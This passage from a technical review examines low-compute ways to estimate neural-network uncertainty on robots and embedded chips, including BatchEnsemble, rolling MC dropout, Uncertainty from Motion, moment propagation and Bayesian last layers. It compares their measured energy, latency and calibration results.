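where ∘ means multiplying entry by entry. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million shared weights, and each member adds only 2,000 numbers. But every member has a different s_i ∘ x, so each needs its own product with W, which takes a million multiplications. BatchEnsemble therefore saves memory and almost no arithmetic. On the Orin, ten members added 1,580 millijoules, only 15% less than ten separate networks.

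Ahmed and colleagues share even more in Tiny Deep Ensemble, whose members differ only in their normalisation layers. These layers subtract each channel's average and divide by its standard deviation, then multiply by one learned number and add another. These learned numbers make up about 1% of a typical network's parameters. An engineer can create the members from a trained network by freezing its other weights and retraining only the normalisation layers.

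The method is meant to need "only one forward pass", but that pass processes a batch with one copy of the image for each member. Every copy goes through every convolution, so Ahmed and colleagues can't be right that the method takes no more computation than a single network. The batch would take about as long as one image only on a chip with enough idle multipliers, and they report latency relative to one network rather than in milliseconds on a particular device.

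Their evidence on quality is mixed too. On ten datasets of numerical predictions, the method's errors were no larger than a deep ensemble's on eight, but its NLL was higher on all ten. On protein structure data, for example, its NLL was 5.05, compared with 2.83 for the ensemble. They attribute the higher NLL to having trained for small errors rather than for NLL. On images, the method's entropy rose more for unfamiliar inputs than a deep ensemble's did. However, they measured the rise relative to each method's entropy on familiar images, so a method that is very confident on those images can score well.

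The next table gives the approximate computation needed for ten members or samples, relative to one ordinary network, assuming that 80% of the computation is in the backbone.

| Method | What the members share | Multiplications | Stored weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Branched MC dropout | Backbone output and all weights | 2.8 | 1 |
| Sub-ensemble | Backbone output and weights | 2.8 | 1 plus nine more heads |
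| Early-exit ensemble | All layers before each exit | 1 plus the extra exits | 1 plus the extra exits |
| BatchEnsemble | The weight matrices | 10 | about 1.02 |
| Tiny Deep Ensemble | Everything but normalisation | 10 | about 1.1 |
| Deep ensemble | Nothing | 10 | 10 |

Only the first three share computation, so BatchEnsemble and Tiny Deep Ensemble save memory but not time on a robot. Sharing weights can also reduce quality. BatchEnsemble, for example, scored worse on the indoor depth images.

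### One sample per camera frame

A camera running at 30 frames per second captures ten frames of almost the same scene in a third of a second, so a robot can use a new dropout mask, or the next member of an ensemble, on each frame. It then runs only one forward pass per frame and estimates uncertainty from the spread of the latest outputs.

*Defensive Perception* (Vogt, Buehler and Schutera, 2023) shares work across frames in the simplest way. Its rolling MC dropout labels every pixel of a street scene and compares the labels at the same pixel position over the last few frames. For three frames, ordinary MC dropout with three samples per frame needs nine forward passes, while the rolling version needs three.

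Spreading the passes across frames raises the measured uncertainty because the scene moves between frames. Nine ordinary dropout passes on one frame gave an average uncertainty of 0.035 on a scale from 0 to 1. One pass on each of nine frames gave 0.065 at 30 frames per second and 0.118 at the lowest frame rate tested. Even at 30 frames per second, then, nearly half of the uncertainty came from motion. Turning would make this much worse. If a camera sees 60 degrees across 224 pixels and the robot turns at 90 degrees per second, the image shifts by 11 pixels per frame, or about 90 pixels over nine frames. The uncertainty estimate would rise whenever the robot turned, even if every label was correct.

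Vogt and colleagues tested rolling MC dropout on video without labels, so they could not compare its uncertainty with the true errors. With ordinary MC dropout, they found a correlation of 0.66 to 0.77 between uncertainty and error in snow, rain, dawn and darkness. They also checked whether a robot can use the labels from a pass with dropout, because otherwise it needs a second pass without dropout. The labelling error stayed at 0.21 up to a dropout rate of 40%. Other networks may tolerate less dropout. The detectors that Müller and colleagues tested coped with a rate of only about 1%.

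Huang, Hsu and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Uncertainty Estimation for Semantic Segmentation in Videos*, correct for motion with optical flow, an estimate of how far each pixel has moved since the last frame. They shift the previous average to its new position and mix in the new output:

new average = α × new output + (1 − α) × shifted old average

They set α to 0.2. If the outputs are independent, this average is as precise as an equally weighted average of (2 − α)/α = 9 samples.

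Optical flow often fails for fast objects and for surfaces that were hidden in the last frame. To detect these failures, Huang and colleagues shift the previous image in the same way and compare it with the new one. Where the brightness differs by more than 10 on a scale of 0 to 255, they raise α to 0.7 to give the new output more weight. The average is then only about as precise as one taken over two samples, so the estimate is noisiest around fast-moving objects.

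On a desktop graphics card, the optical-flow method cut the time for one labelling network from 2.00 seconds with 50 dropout passes to 0.18 seconds, while the average overlap between predicted and true regions fell from 63.7% to 62.5%. The labelling network took only 0.04 of the 0.18 seconds, and most of the rest went to a second neural network that estimated the flow. Four dropout passes on every frame would have taken the same 0.18 seconds without any tracking. For a network six times slower, the method took 0.37 seconds, compared with 1.17 for five dropout passes, so optical flow is worthwhile only when the main network is much slower than the flow network.

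### Uncertainty from Motion

Sudhakar and colleagues use geometry instead of the flow network. With a depth map and the camera's position, the robot can locate every pixel in the room and check whether two frames place the same surface in the same spot. Their first method, Uncertainty from Motion (UfM), stored these locations as separate points, which grew to millions of points and about 75 megabytes in a single room. Its successor, UfM*, replaces the points with a few hundred three-dimensional Gaussians, each a soft ellipsoid that covers a patch of surface. For each frame, the computer takes five steps.

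1. It runs one network once to get a depth map. The network can be the same every time, a dropout network with a new mask, or the next member of an ensemble.
2. It groups neighbouring pixels into patches, starting a new patch where the depth jumps, and fits a Gaussian to each. It discards patches of fewer than 2,000 pixels, so a frame of 224 × 224 pixels gives at most 25.
3. It uses the camera's movement to work out where the stored Gaussians should now appear in the image, and matches each new Gaussian to any stored ones that it overlaps there by more than a set amount.
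4. It measures how far apart the matched Gaussians are in the room, updates a running average of this disagreement, and merges them.
5. It gives each pixel a weighted average of the disagreement of nearby Gaussians, and adds this to the variance that the network predicted.

Matching the Gaussians in the image rather than in 3D space matters because two frames can place the same chair at different distances. In 3D space, the chair's two Gaussians might not overlap, and the computer would treat them as two objects instead of one whose distance is uncertain.

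The disagreement is the squared Wasserstein distance, which compares both position and shape. Along a single direction, it equals

(difference in means)² + (difference in standard deviations)²

Suppose the stored Gaussian puts a chair at 2.0 metres and the new frame puts it at 2.3, with the same shape. The new disagreement is 0.3² = 0.09 square metres. If the running average was 0.01 and the stored Gaussian has three times the weight of the new one, the average becomes ¾ × 0.01 + ¼ × 0.09 = 0.03. If the network predicted a standard deviation of 10 centimetres, a variance of 0.01, adding the average gives a total variance of 0.04 and a standard deviation of 20 centimetres. If the depth is wrong by 30 centimetres, this lowers the pixel's NLL from 3.1 to 0.4.

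The next table gives results for the same 100 indoor sequences. The energy figures again include only the extra energy used to estimate uncertainty, not the energy used to predict depth.

| Method | Passes per frame | Energy per image | NLL | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 1 | 10 mJ | 4.10 | 0.24 |
| Deep ensemble | 10 | 1,857 mJ | 1.33 | 0.17 |
| UfM* with the single network | 1 | 61 mJ | 1.11 | 0.13 |
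| UfM* with MC dropout | 1 | 61 mJ | 1.12 | 0.13 |
| UfM* with MC dropout | 10 | 1,815 mJ | 1.09 | 0.13 |
| UfM* with an ensemble | 1 | 66 mJ | 0.96 | 0.12 |
| UfM* with an ensemble | 10 | 1,810 mJ | 0.72 | 0.12 |

With a single network, UfM* had an ECE 24% lower than the deep ensemble's, or 28% lower on a second version of the score, while using 3% of the ensemble's energy and 0.02% of its memory. UfM* scored the same with or without dropout, and ten dropout passes per frame were hardly better than one. The improvement came from seeing the scene from different positions. Rotating through an ensemble may help a little more, but the difference between 0.96 and 1.11 is within the margin of error, and the robot would need about 1.4 gigabytes to store the ten networks.

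The method also works on networks that don't output uncertainty estimates. Applied to Depth Anything V2 without retraining, it gave an ECE of 0.14, compared with 0.23 for the older point-based version.

On the Orin's main processor, UfM* took about 24 milliseconds per image, most of it for the last step. It also ran on the 130-gram car, using two cores of the Raspberry Pi's Arm Cortex-A76 processor while the camera's accelerator ran the depth network. On the car, it processed 30 frames per second at 63 millijoules per image, or about 1.9 watts, roughly the same as the 1.85 watts drawn by the camera and its accelerator. UfM* saves much compared with an ensemble, which the car could not run at all, but it still uses a substantial part of the car's power.

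### Camera position, moving objects and overlapping views

UfM* requires the camera's motion as an input. The indoor dataset came with camera positions that software had calculated from the recordings, and Sudhakar and colleagues found that the method still worked well after they added modest errors to those positions. A rotation error of one degree moves a surface three metres away by about 5 centimetres, which adds little to the disagreement. An error of five degrees moves it by 26 centimetres, about as much as the chair in the example, and the robot would then treat a correct depth map as uncertain.

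The 63 millijoules probably don't include the energy used to estimate the car's position. The car drove in a room with a motion-capture system, and Wiley and colleagues list position estimation among the tasks done off the car. Many robots already calculate their position for navigation, so this adds no work for them. A robot that doesn't would have to fit the calculation on the same processor.

The method also assumes that nothing in the scene moves. A pedestrian walking at 1.5 metres per second moves 1.5 metres in one second, so correct depth predictions made one second apart disagree and trigger a false warning about the pedestrian. A false warning is safer than false confidence, but a robot in a busy corridor might slow down all the time. Sudhakar and colleagues leave moving objects to future work.

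When the camera has seen a surface only once, there is no earlier view to compare, so the method adds no uncertainty. When Sudhakar and colleagues skipped frames to reduce the overlap between views, the advantage over the plain network gradually shrank towards zero. This is a drawback for a robot rounding a corner, because the new corridor is unfamiliar and the extra warning arrives only after a few frames.

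A similar problem arises when the robot stands still, because a fixed network gives nearly the same depth map for every frame, whether the map is right or wrong. Dropout or an alternating ensemble could help, because the outputs would differ even if the images did not. A stationary robot also has time for several full passes.

### Comparing recent outputs on a microcontroller

A microcontroller that sorts images or sounds into classes has no depth map to check. *TCUQ* describes a method that stores a short history of the classifier's outputs, 16 steps for images and 20 for sounds, and compares the present output with those from one, two and four steps earlier. It calculates four signals:

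- how much the class probabilities have changed
- how much the internal features have changed
- how often the chosen class has changed
- how unsure the present output is, judged by its top probability and its lead over the runner-up

A formula with five parameters combines these into a score between 0 and 1. Engineers fit the parameters in advance on labelled examples that include distorted and unfamiliar inputs. A history of 16 steps takes only 672 bytes if each step stores ten class values and 32 feature values at 8 bits each.

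The paper tests how well the score warns of a drop in accuracy, using the area under the precision–recall curve, which is 1 if every alarm is correct and no drop is missed. On distorted handwritten digits, the method reached 0.66, a deep ensemble 0.55 and the plain network 0.54. On distorted speech, the values were 0.63, 0.57 and 0.52. The method added little running time, though the paper's tables give different figures. For CIFAR-10 on the larger chip, one table lists 59.5 milliseconds for the method and 58.3 for the plain network, while another lists 8.9 and 8.3.

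These tests provide little evidence of how the method would perform on a robot's camera. The image "streams" were still photographs and digits placed one after another, so the object usually changed from one image to the next. Sudden changes of class are normal in such a stream, but in real video they suggest that something is wrong. The signals based on history still carried some information, since removing them lowered the score on CIFAR-10 from 0.54 to 0.46. The method also had an advantage over the plain network because it was fitted on examples of the kind of distortion it was meant to detect.

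The classifier refuses to answer when its score, combined with low confidence, exceeds a threshold. A running version of conformal prediction adjusts the threshold so that about 10% of inputs exceed it. In lasting fog, the threshold would rise with the scores, and the robot would gradually treat fog as normal. A separate limit caps long-run refusals at 15% of inputs, so the classifier would have to answer at least 85% of inputs over time, even if nearly all its answers were wrong.

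### Errors that every view repeats

If the depth predictions for two frames place the same motionless surface in different positions, and the matching and the camera position are correct, at least one of the predictions must be wrong. Predictions that agree can still both be wrong.

Suppose a wall is 4 metres away and the network predicts every distance one metre too short. It predicts 3 metres, and after the robot has moved one metre closer, it predicts 2. Both predictions put the wall 3 metres from the starting point, so the disagreement is zero. If the network instead halves every distance, it predicts 2 metres and then 1.5, which puts the wall 2.0 and then 2.5 metres from the starting point. The disagreement is half a metre, but the first prediction was wrong by two metres.

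Disagreement between views differs from epistemic uncertainty because, with a fixed network, only the input changes, not the weights. Sudhakar and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot easily separate the causes of disagreement. A change in lighting is closer to aleatoric uncertainty, and a change of ensemble member is epistemic. Sometimes a new view simply contains more information, as when stepping back from a photograph on a wall reveals that the scene in it is flat. The network's own variance output may already include some of the uncertainty that appears as disagreement, so adding the two can count it twice. UfM* made some accurate predictions look less certain than they should have.

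Huang and colleagues' results suggest that mixing these causes can weaken a measure designed for epistemic uncertainty. They ranked video frames by uncertainty and by actual error, then compared the two rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. When they replaced 50 passes per frame with flow-corrected averaging, tau rose slightly for entropy, from 0.647 to 0.662, but fell for mutual information, the epistemic measure, from 0.671 to 0.620.

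A robot can decide whether to slow down without identifying why predictions differ between views. The cause matters more when the robot selects images for retraining, because more examples may help if the network lacked relevant training data, but they won't remove variation caused by a flickering lamp.

Sudhakar and colleagues gave UfM* its hardest test by running depth networks they had trained in rooms on forests, city streets and driving videos, where accuracy was close to zero. Both the deep ensemble and UfM* were far too confident on these outdoor scenes. Errors there can reach tens or hundreds of metres, but if a network's predictions vary by only a metre or so, the predictions from different views or ensemble members can't differ by much more than that.

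## Calculating the spread by formula instead of sampling

The four-unit layer in the earlier example had an exact formula for its variance under dropout. Moment propagation extends this kind of formula to a whole network. Each layer receives a mean and a variance for every input, instead of a single number, and calculates a mean and a variance for every output. One such pass replaces all T samples and has no sampling error. If it is accurate and fast enough, the fifth premise, that no calculation does as well as sampling with less compute, is false.

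### One linear layer and one ReLU

A linear layer multiplies its inputs by weights and adds up the results. Suppose input i has mean m_i and variance s_i², and its weight is w_i. With a dropout rate of r and the usual division by 1 − r, and leaving out any constant term, the output has

mean = Σ w_i m_i

variance = Σ w_i² (s_i² + r m_i²) / (1 − r)

The s_i² term carries forward the uncertainty from earlier layers, and the r m_i² term adds the uncertainty from this layer's dropout. If the layer has Gaussian weights instead of dropout, with means μ_i and standard deviations σ_i, the variance is Σ (μ_i² s_i² + σ_i² m_i² + σ_i² s_i²).

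If the input to a ReLU is Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation σ, its output has

mean = μ Φ(μ/σ) + σ φ(μ/σ)

mean square = (μ² + σ²) Φ(μ/σ) + μσ φ(μ/σ)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian falls below z and φ(z) is the height of its curve at z. Subtracting the squared mean from the mean square gives the variance.

Suppose three fixed inputs contribute 1, 0.5 and −1 to a unit, and the dropout rate is 0.5. The surviving contributions double, so each pass adds up a subset of 2, 1 and −2. The eight possible subsets are equally likely, and their totals are 0, 2, 1, −2, 3, 0, −1 and 1. Averaging over all eight gives the result that sampling would approach as the number of passes grows.

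| Quantity | All eight masks | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Mean before the ReLU | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Variance before the ReLU | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| Mean after the ReLU | 0.875 | 0.881 |
| Variance after the ReLU | 1.11 | 1.08 |

The formula's final variance is about 2% too low. An estimate from ten random passes would typically be wrong by about 40%.

### Non-Gaussian outputs and ignored correlations

The linear formulas are exact if the inputs are uncorrelated, and the ReLU formulas are exact if the input is Gaussian. The eight totals above are far from Gaussian, yet the error was small. In wide layers, each unit adds up many inputs, which usually brings the total closer to a Gaussian.

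The output of a ReLU is never exactly Gaussian. In the example, half of the masks give exactly zero, whereas a Gaussian with the same mean and variance would put about 20% of its probability on negative values, which a ReLU cannot output. This mismatch causes little error if the next layer adds up many such outputs, but the errors can accumulate in a deep network.

Correlations between units can cause larger errors. Dropping an input removes it from every unit that receives it, so those units' outputs tend to rise and fall together. If a second unit has the same weights as the one in the example and the next layer adds their outputs, the true variance is four times 1.11, or about 4.4, but calculating it by assuming the outputs are independent gives only 2.2. If the next layer subtracts one output from the other, the true variance is zero, but the same calculation still gives 2.2. Avoiding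 this error requires storing a covariance for every pair of units, about half a million numbers for a layer with 1,000 outputs.

A perfect formula would only reproduce the spread that infinitely many samples would give. Where dropout's spread does not widen in a gap in the training data, moment propagation has the same problem, though its result is less noisy.

### From fully connected networks to convolutions

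An early method for small devices avoided sampling in a simpler way. Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2017), in *RDeepSense*, trained fully connected networks with dropout and, for tasks that predict a quantity, gave them a second output for the variance. If T masks give means μ_t and variances v_t, the full variance is

(average of the v_t) + (variance of the μ_t)

RDeepSense runs the network once with dropout off. This approximates the first term, the network's own estimate of the noise, but omits the second, the disagreement between masks.

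Yao and colleagues tested this on an Intel Edison, a small board with a 500 MHz dual-core processor. The tasks were estimating blood pressure, taxi journey times and gas concentrations, and recognising a person's activity. Drawing 20 samples from the same network took about 20 times as much time and energy, but lowered the negative log-likelihood (NLL) by at most 0.04 (from 3.77 to 3.73 on gas concentrations, for example). An ensemble of ten networks had a much lower, and so better, NLL on taxi journeys (4.81 compared with 7.70), though its predictions were less accurate.

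These results suggest that the discarded term matters little on familiar data. But that term should grow on unfamiliar inputs, and the only new condition tested was a person whose movements were not in the training data.

A later method, ApDeepSense, propagated means and variances, but only through fully connected layers. *Sampling-free Epistemic Uncertainty Estimation Using Approximated Variance Propagation* (Postels, Ferroni and colleagues, 2019) applied the idea to networks for image segmentation and depth estimation. It treated each nonlinearity as a straight line around its mean input. For a ReLU with a positive mean input, this leaves the variance unchanged, so the variance in the example above would be 2.25 after the ReLU instead of 1.11.

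Awano and Hashimoto (2020) simplified the formulas by replacing the ReLU with a quadratic function in their network, BYNQNet. The square of a Gaussian with mean μ and variance σ² has mean μ² + σ² and variance 4μ²σ² + 2σ⁴, so a chip can calculate both using only additions and multiplications, without the normal cumulative distribution function Φ. This suits FPGAs, the kind of chip they used, but the formulas don't apply to most existing networks, which use other nonlinearities.

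Qendro and colleagues worked out the dropout formulas for convolutional layers. One convolution with the ordinary weights gives the means, and another with the squared weights gives the variances. A network already trained with dropout needs no retraining. The program then draws sample scores from the final Gaussians and averages their softmax outputs, which takes little time because the network itself runs only once. The method had little effect on running time and added at most 5% to the memory used on the Jetson boards. The table compares its NLL with that of the other methods.

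| Task | Plain network | Formula | MC dropout, 30 passes | Ensemble of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activity from phones and watches | 42.1 | 2.56 | 4.13 | 4.36 |
| Activity from body-worn sensors | 12.4 | 2.39 | 2.28 | 3.60 |
| Spoken words | 2.11 | 1.01 | 1.08 | 1.08 |

The formula beat 30 passes of MC dropout on two of the three tasks, which is odd because it is meant to approximate MC dropout. One possible reason is that Qendro and colleagues also gave the network's inputs a variance, calculated from the training data. This extra variance lowers confidence everywhere, which helps a network as overconfident as this one. Temperature scaling might have achieved some of the same improvement, but they did not compare against it.

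### A probabilistic pass on Arm processors

Klein's dissertation uses the formulas for Gaussian weights in a method called the probabilistic forward pass. Wolfgang Roth had proposed it earlier, and Klein and colleagues made it run on embedded processors. They first train a Gaussian variational network by sampling, then copy its means and variances into a network that uses the formulas. They multiply all the variances by a single factor, between 0.3 and 0.6 depending on the network, and usually fine-tune the result briefly. Training with the formulas from the start worked badly on larger networks. It reached only 74% accuracy on the small photographs of CIFAR-10, compared with 91% for training by sampling first.

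Klein calls the rescaling "calibration" and suspects that it corrects errors that build up as the method turns each layer's output back into a Gaussian. But the team chose the factor by how well the network detected unfamiliar images, not by whether its confidence matched its accuracy. They report neither expected calibration error (ECE) nor NLL, so their results don't show whether a planner that needs correct probabilities could rely on the network's.

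The next table shows accuracy and a detection score for sampling and for the fine-tuned formula method. The detection score is the chance that an unfamiliar image receives a higher uncertainty than a familiar one, so random guessing would score 50%. The unfamiliar images are clothes for the networks trained on digits and house numbers for the networks trained on photographs. CINIC-10 has the same ten-class format as CIFAR-10 but includes harder images.

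| Network and data | Accuracy: sampling, formula | Detection: sampling, formula |
|---|---|---|
| Small fully connected network, digits | 96.3%, 97.1% | 81.2%, 90.4% |
| LeNet-5, digits | 98.7%, 98.5% | 98.6%, 98.5% |
| ResNet-18, digits | 99.4%, 99.3% | 99.4%, 94.0% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 91.5%, 91.2% | 89.2%, 95.9% |
| ResNet-18, CINIC-10 | 81.5%, 63.9% | 86.2%, 78.3% |

The formula did better than sampling on CIFAR-10, perhaps partly because the team had tuned it for detection. On CINIC-10 it lost almost 18 percentage points of accuracy, which would be unacceptable for most robots. The comparison included nothing like street scenes or cluttered rooms, which are more complicated than these tiny photographs.

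Gaussian outputs can also hide some kinds of disagreement. If half of the samples confidently predict "obstacle" and the other half "free", the scores form two separate clusters. A single Gaussian also assigns probability to the undecided predictions between them, so some of the epistemic uncertainty appears to be aleatoric. Klein found that, in an artificial case of strong disagreement, the Gaussian version preserved the total uncertainty but underestimated mutual information, the epistemic part, by 44%. This would not affect a robot that slows down whenever the total is high, but one that collects images for retraining might miss useful ones.

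The reported speed-ups over sampling are very large. The next table shows the time to process one image on the Arm Cortex-A76, the type of processor in the 130-gram car's Raspberry Pi.

| Network | Ordinary pass | Formula pass | 30 samples | Reported speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small fully connected network | 0.04 ms | 0.06 ms | 227 ms | 3,657 |
| LeNet-5 | 0.13 ms | 0.50 ms | 273 ms | 543 |
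| ResNet-18 | 13 ms | 158 ms | 14,742 ms | 93 |

Most of this 93-fold speed-up comes from the software. The samples ran in Pyro, a general-purpose tool for probabilistic models, while the other two versions ran as compiled programs tuned for the processor. Thirty passes of the ordinary ResNet-18, compiled in the same way, would take about 390 milliseconds. Gaussian samples need roughly twice as many multiplications, so 30 of them might take about 780 milliseconds. The formula would then be about five times faster than sampling.

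The formula may not be faster than MC dropout. Ten tuned dropout passes of ResNet-18 would take about 130 milliseconds, compared with 158 for one formula pass. On the older Cortex-A72, the ten passes would take about 350 milliseconds, compared with 763 for the formula. Ten passes are usually enough to rank varied images, and the robot can stop after fewer if it must, whereas a formula pass gives no result until it finishes.

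The formula pass is slow partly because it needs about three multiplications per weight instead of one. ReLU and pooling layers, which take little time in an ordinary network, also become slow because each value requires exponentials and related functions. In the tuned LeNet-5, these layers took 57% of the time on the Cortex-A72. The pass also needs twice as much memory for weights and intermediate results. On a processor like this, propagating moments through every layer is attractive for small networks but hard to justify for deep ones.

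### Keeping only the last layer Bayesian

Most of that work disappears if only the last layer has uncertain weights. The backbone then runs once in the ordinary way and produces a list of features h. If the last layer's weights have covariance matrix Σ and the noise in the data has variance σ², the prediction has

variance = σ² + hᵀ Σ h

The second term is the epistemic part. If the designer ignores correlations between weights, Σ contains only the variances v_i, and this term becomes the sum of h_i² v_i. The formula is exact for a depth network with Gaussian last-layer weights, because a sum of Gaussian weights multiplied by fixed numbers is also Gaussian. A classifier still needs an approximation for the softmax.

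Ignoring correlations saves a lot of computation when the network makes a prediction for every pixel. With 128 features and 224 × 224 pixels, using the full covariance matrix takes about 820 million multiplications per image, while using only the variances takes about 6 million.

Last-layer methods differ mainly in how they obtain Σ. A Laplace approximation starts from a trained network and fits a Gaussian centred on its weights, with a width that matches the curvature of the loss. For a linear output, this gives

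Σ = (HᵀH/σ² + I/s²)⁻¹

where each row of H contains the features of one training image, I is the identity matrix and s² is the prior variance of the weights. Suppose σ² and s² are both 1. If a feature had the value 1 in 1,000 training images and never occurred with any other, its weight has a variance of about 0.001. The weight of a feature that was always zero keeps its prior variance of 1. A new image that activates the unused feature therefore gets about 1,000 times as much epistemic variance as one that activates the familiar feature equally strongly. Standard dropout has no such mechanism, because its rate is the same for both features.

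A variational last layer learns Σ during training by minimising the same objective F as other variational networks. At run time it uses the same variance formula as Laplace. Engineers can add Laplace to a trained network, while variational training can also adapt the backbone.

Klein reproduces a comparison by Steger and colleagues on handwritten digits. Adding a last-layer Laplace approximation reduced the expected calibration error from 2.8% to 2.0%. The detection score for telling clothes from ambiguous digits rose from 76% to 93%, close to the 94% of an ensemble of five networks. The ensemble still had a better negative log-likelihood, 0.50 compared with 0.56.

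Klein and colleagues also tried their formula method on a ResNet-18 with only the last layer Bayesian. The time fell from 1,025 to 36 milliseconds, and the detection score on CIFAR-10 was almost the same, 95.6% compared with 95.9%. On CINIC-10, however, accuracy fell to 38%, compared with 82% for the sampled version of the same network. They suggest that the Gaussian approximation contributes to such losses. That seems unlikely here, because the scores of a network with fixed features and Gaussian last-layer weights are Gaussian. The cause may be how they transferred or fine-tuned the network.

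### Segmentation on a Jetson AGX Xavier

In *Uncertainty in Real-Time Semantic Segmentation on Embedded Systems*, Goan and Fookes (2023) applied the last-layer method to networks that label every pixel. To estimate the weight variances, they continued training each pretrained network for 5,000 steps. After the first 1,000, they recorded the last layer's weights every 50 steps, and used the variance of each weight across these 80 snapshots. They kept the means at their pretrained values. They compiled the networks with TensorRT and ran them on a Jetson AGX Xavier, an older GPU module.

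Adding the uncertainty estimate slowed PIDNet, the fastest of the networks, from 84 to 69 frames per second on the street scenes of Cityscapes. The estimate added about 2.6 milliseconds to a pass of 11.9 milliseconds, whereas a second full pass would have cut the rate to about 42 frames per second. The average overlap between predicted and true regions barely changed, from 84.9% to 84.5%. The slowdown varied widely in other tests, with one network losing only 9% of its speed on Cityscapes and another losing 40% on CoCoStuff, a collection of everyday photographs.

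To turn the scores into probabilities, Goan and Fookes calculate the mean of each score's exponential, which is exp(μ + v/2) for a Gaussian score with mean μ and variance v. They divide this value for each class by the total over all classes, which favours classes with uncertain scores. Suppose two classes both have a mean score of zero, but one score has a variance of 1 and the other is certain. By symmetry, the average probability of each class should be 50%, but this method gives the uncertain class 62%. The variances were probably small, since accuracy hardly changed.

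They also needed a variance for each class probability. The standard approximation could overflow in their 16-bit arithmetic, so they replaced it with a simpler expression that is not equivalent. A robot could still use the result as a warning score, but should not treat it as the variance of a probability.

Goan and Fookes judged the uncertainty by looking at maps of it. Epistemic uncertainty was highest inside objects, and aleatoric uncertainty along their edges. The pattern at the edges matches what Kendall and Gal found, but the high epistemic uncertainty inside objects is harder to interpret because the sum of h_i² v_i grows with the magnitude of the features. It could be high wherever an object produces strong features, even if the label is correct.

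Readers cannot tell from the maps whether the uncertain pixels were the mislabelled ones, whether 80% confidence meant 80% accuracy, or whether uncertainty would rise in fog. Goan and Fookes report no ECE, NLL or ranking score, and they did not compare their maps with the entropy of the plain network's softmax, which they could have computed at close to 84 frames per second. Their experiment shows that the calculation is fast enough for a robot, but not whether the result justifies the extra 2.6 milliseconds.

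### When unfamiliar images produce familiar features

The main objection to last-layer methods is that they cannot detect differences between inputs that the backbone has discarded. If a fog bank produces the same features as a pale wall, hᵀΣh is identical for both images, however good the estimate of Σ. Ordinary training allows this because it does not penalise the backbone for discarding differences that don't affect the training labels. MC dropout confined to the head has the same weakness.

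The backbone may often preserve enough of the difference between familiar and unfamiliar inputs for a Bayesian last layer to detect it. When Klein and colleagues used sampling on CIFAR-10, a network with only its last layer Bayesian scored 89.0% at detecting house numbers, compared with 89.2% for a fully Bayesian network. On CINIC-10, which is harder, the scores were 81.0% and 86.2%, which suggests that a non-Bayesian backbone can lose some of the difference, especially on harder data. Making every layer random doesn't guarantee a warning either, because dropout's spread can stay flat across gaps in the training data.

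Designers can also change the training. They can constrain the backbone so that different images keep different features, as distance-based methods do. Klein instead describes training the heads of a sub-ensemble to disagree on unlabelled images from outside the training set. With ten heads on LeNet-5, this gave a detection score of 99.5%, compared with 96.6% for the probabilistic forward pass before fine-tuning. It was also faster on the Cortex-A76, taking 0.27 milliseconds per image instead of 0.50. However, the heads can still disagree only about differences that the features preserve, and training them on one kind of unfamiliar image does not ensure that they will disagree about another.

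A compromise is to make both the first and last layers Bayesian. Klein and colleagues cite earlier work that found these two layers contribute most to the quality of the uncertainty estimate. But uncertainty that starts in the first layer has to pass through all the others, so the robot would again need either repeated full passes or the slow formulas for every layer. Before adding that computation, a designer could run the trained backbone on a few hundred foggy images and check whether their features differ from those of clear images. If the features do not differ, no choice of Σ will produce a warning.

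## Networks that report uncertainty in a single pass

Moment propagation and Bayesian last layers start from a distribution over weights and calculate its effect without sampling. Designers can also omit that distribution and either train a network to output its own uncertainty or measure how unusual an image's features are. Most of these methods add very little computation at run time, so comparing them with sampling directly tests the premise that no method requiring less computation does as well.

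### An extra output for the variance

A depth network can estimate its own noise by outputting a variance s² as well as a depth for each pixel. Training minimises the negative log-likelihood (NLL) for depth, (error)² / (2s²) + ½ ln(2πs²). This loss is lowest when s² equals the squared error, since a smaller s² increases the first term and a larger one increases the second, so the training data doesn't need to include correct variances. The error on an individual pixel can't be predicted from the image, so the network learns the average squared error for pixels that look alike. If its errors at three similar chair edges are 0.5, 0.1 and 0.1 metres, the best variance for all three is 0.09 square metres, a standard deviation of 0.3 metres.

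The single network in Sudhakar and colleagues' tests used this kind of output, called a variance head. On the Jetson AGX Orin, it added 2 milliseconds to the larger depth network's 27-millisecond pass and less than 1 millisecond to FastDepth's 12-millisecond pass.

In *A critical synthesis of uncertainty quantification and foundation models in monocular depth estimation*, Landgraf, Qin and Ulrich (2026) compared a variance head with sampling on Depth Anything V2. They fine-tuned the pretrained network to predict distances in metres on four datasets: indoor rooms, city streets, household objects and aerial photographs. They left out deep ensembles because each member would have to start from random weights and so lose the pretraining. Deep ensembles pose the same problem for any robot that depends on a large pretrained network.

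The next table shows their results for the smallest version of the network. To calculate the ranking error, they removed the most uncertain pixels first and measured the depth error in the rest, then compared this with the result of removing the pixels with the largest depth errors first. A perfect ranking would score zero. The columns can't be compared with one another because the distances differ so much.

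| Method | Time | Rooms | Streets | Objects | Aerial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance head | 12.9 ms | 0.068 | 2.19 | 0.136 | 3.17 |
| MC dropout, 10 passes | 128.4 ms | 0.082 | 3.64 | 0.185 | 2.98 |
| Ten heads, shared backbone | 36.5 ms | 0.091 | 2.86 | 0.235 | 3.38 |
| Test-time augmentation | 40.0 ms | 0.091 | 4.41 | 0.200 | 2.89 |
| Learned confidence | 12.9 ms | 0.170 | 6.00 | 0.424 | 3.09 |

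The plain network also takes 12.9 milliseconds, so the variance head added almost no running time. It ranked pixels best on three of the four datasets, including the household objects, where the training images were synthetic and the test images were real photographs. A second output also needs a suitable training loss. Learned confidence has a second output too, but it uses a different loss, and on the household objects its uncertainty tended to be lower where the error was higher.

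Landgraf and colleagues call the variance head the most consistent method, but its lead on the street scenes disappeared with the larger versions of the network. With the largest version, the ten heads had a ranking error of 2.62 and the variance head 2.93. The correlation between uncertainty and error was 0.70 for the ten heads and 0.53 for the variance head. The ten heads took 132 milliseconds and the variance head 57, so a robot's designers would have to decide whether the better ranking was worth the extra 75 milliseconds.

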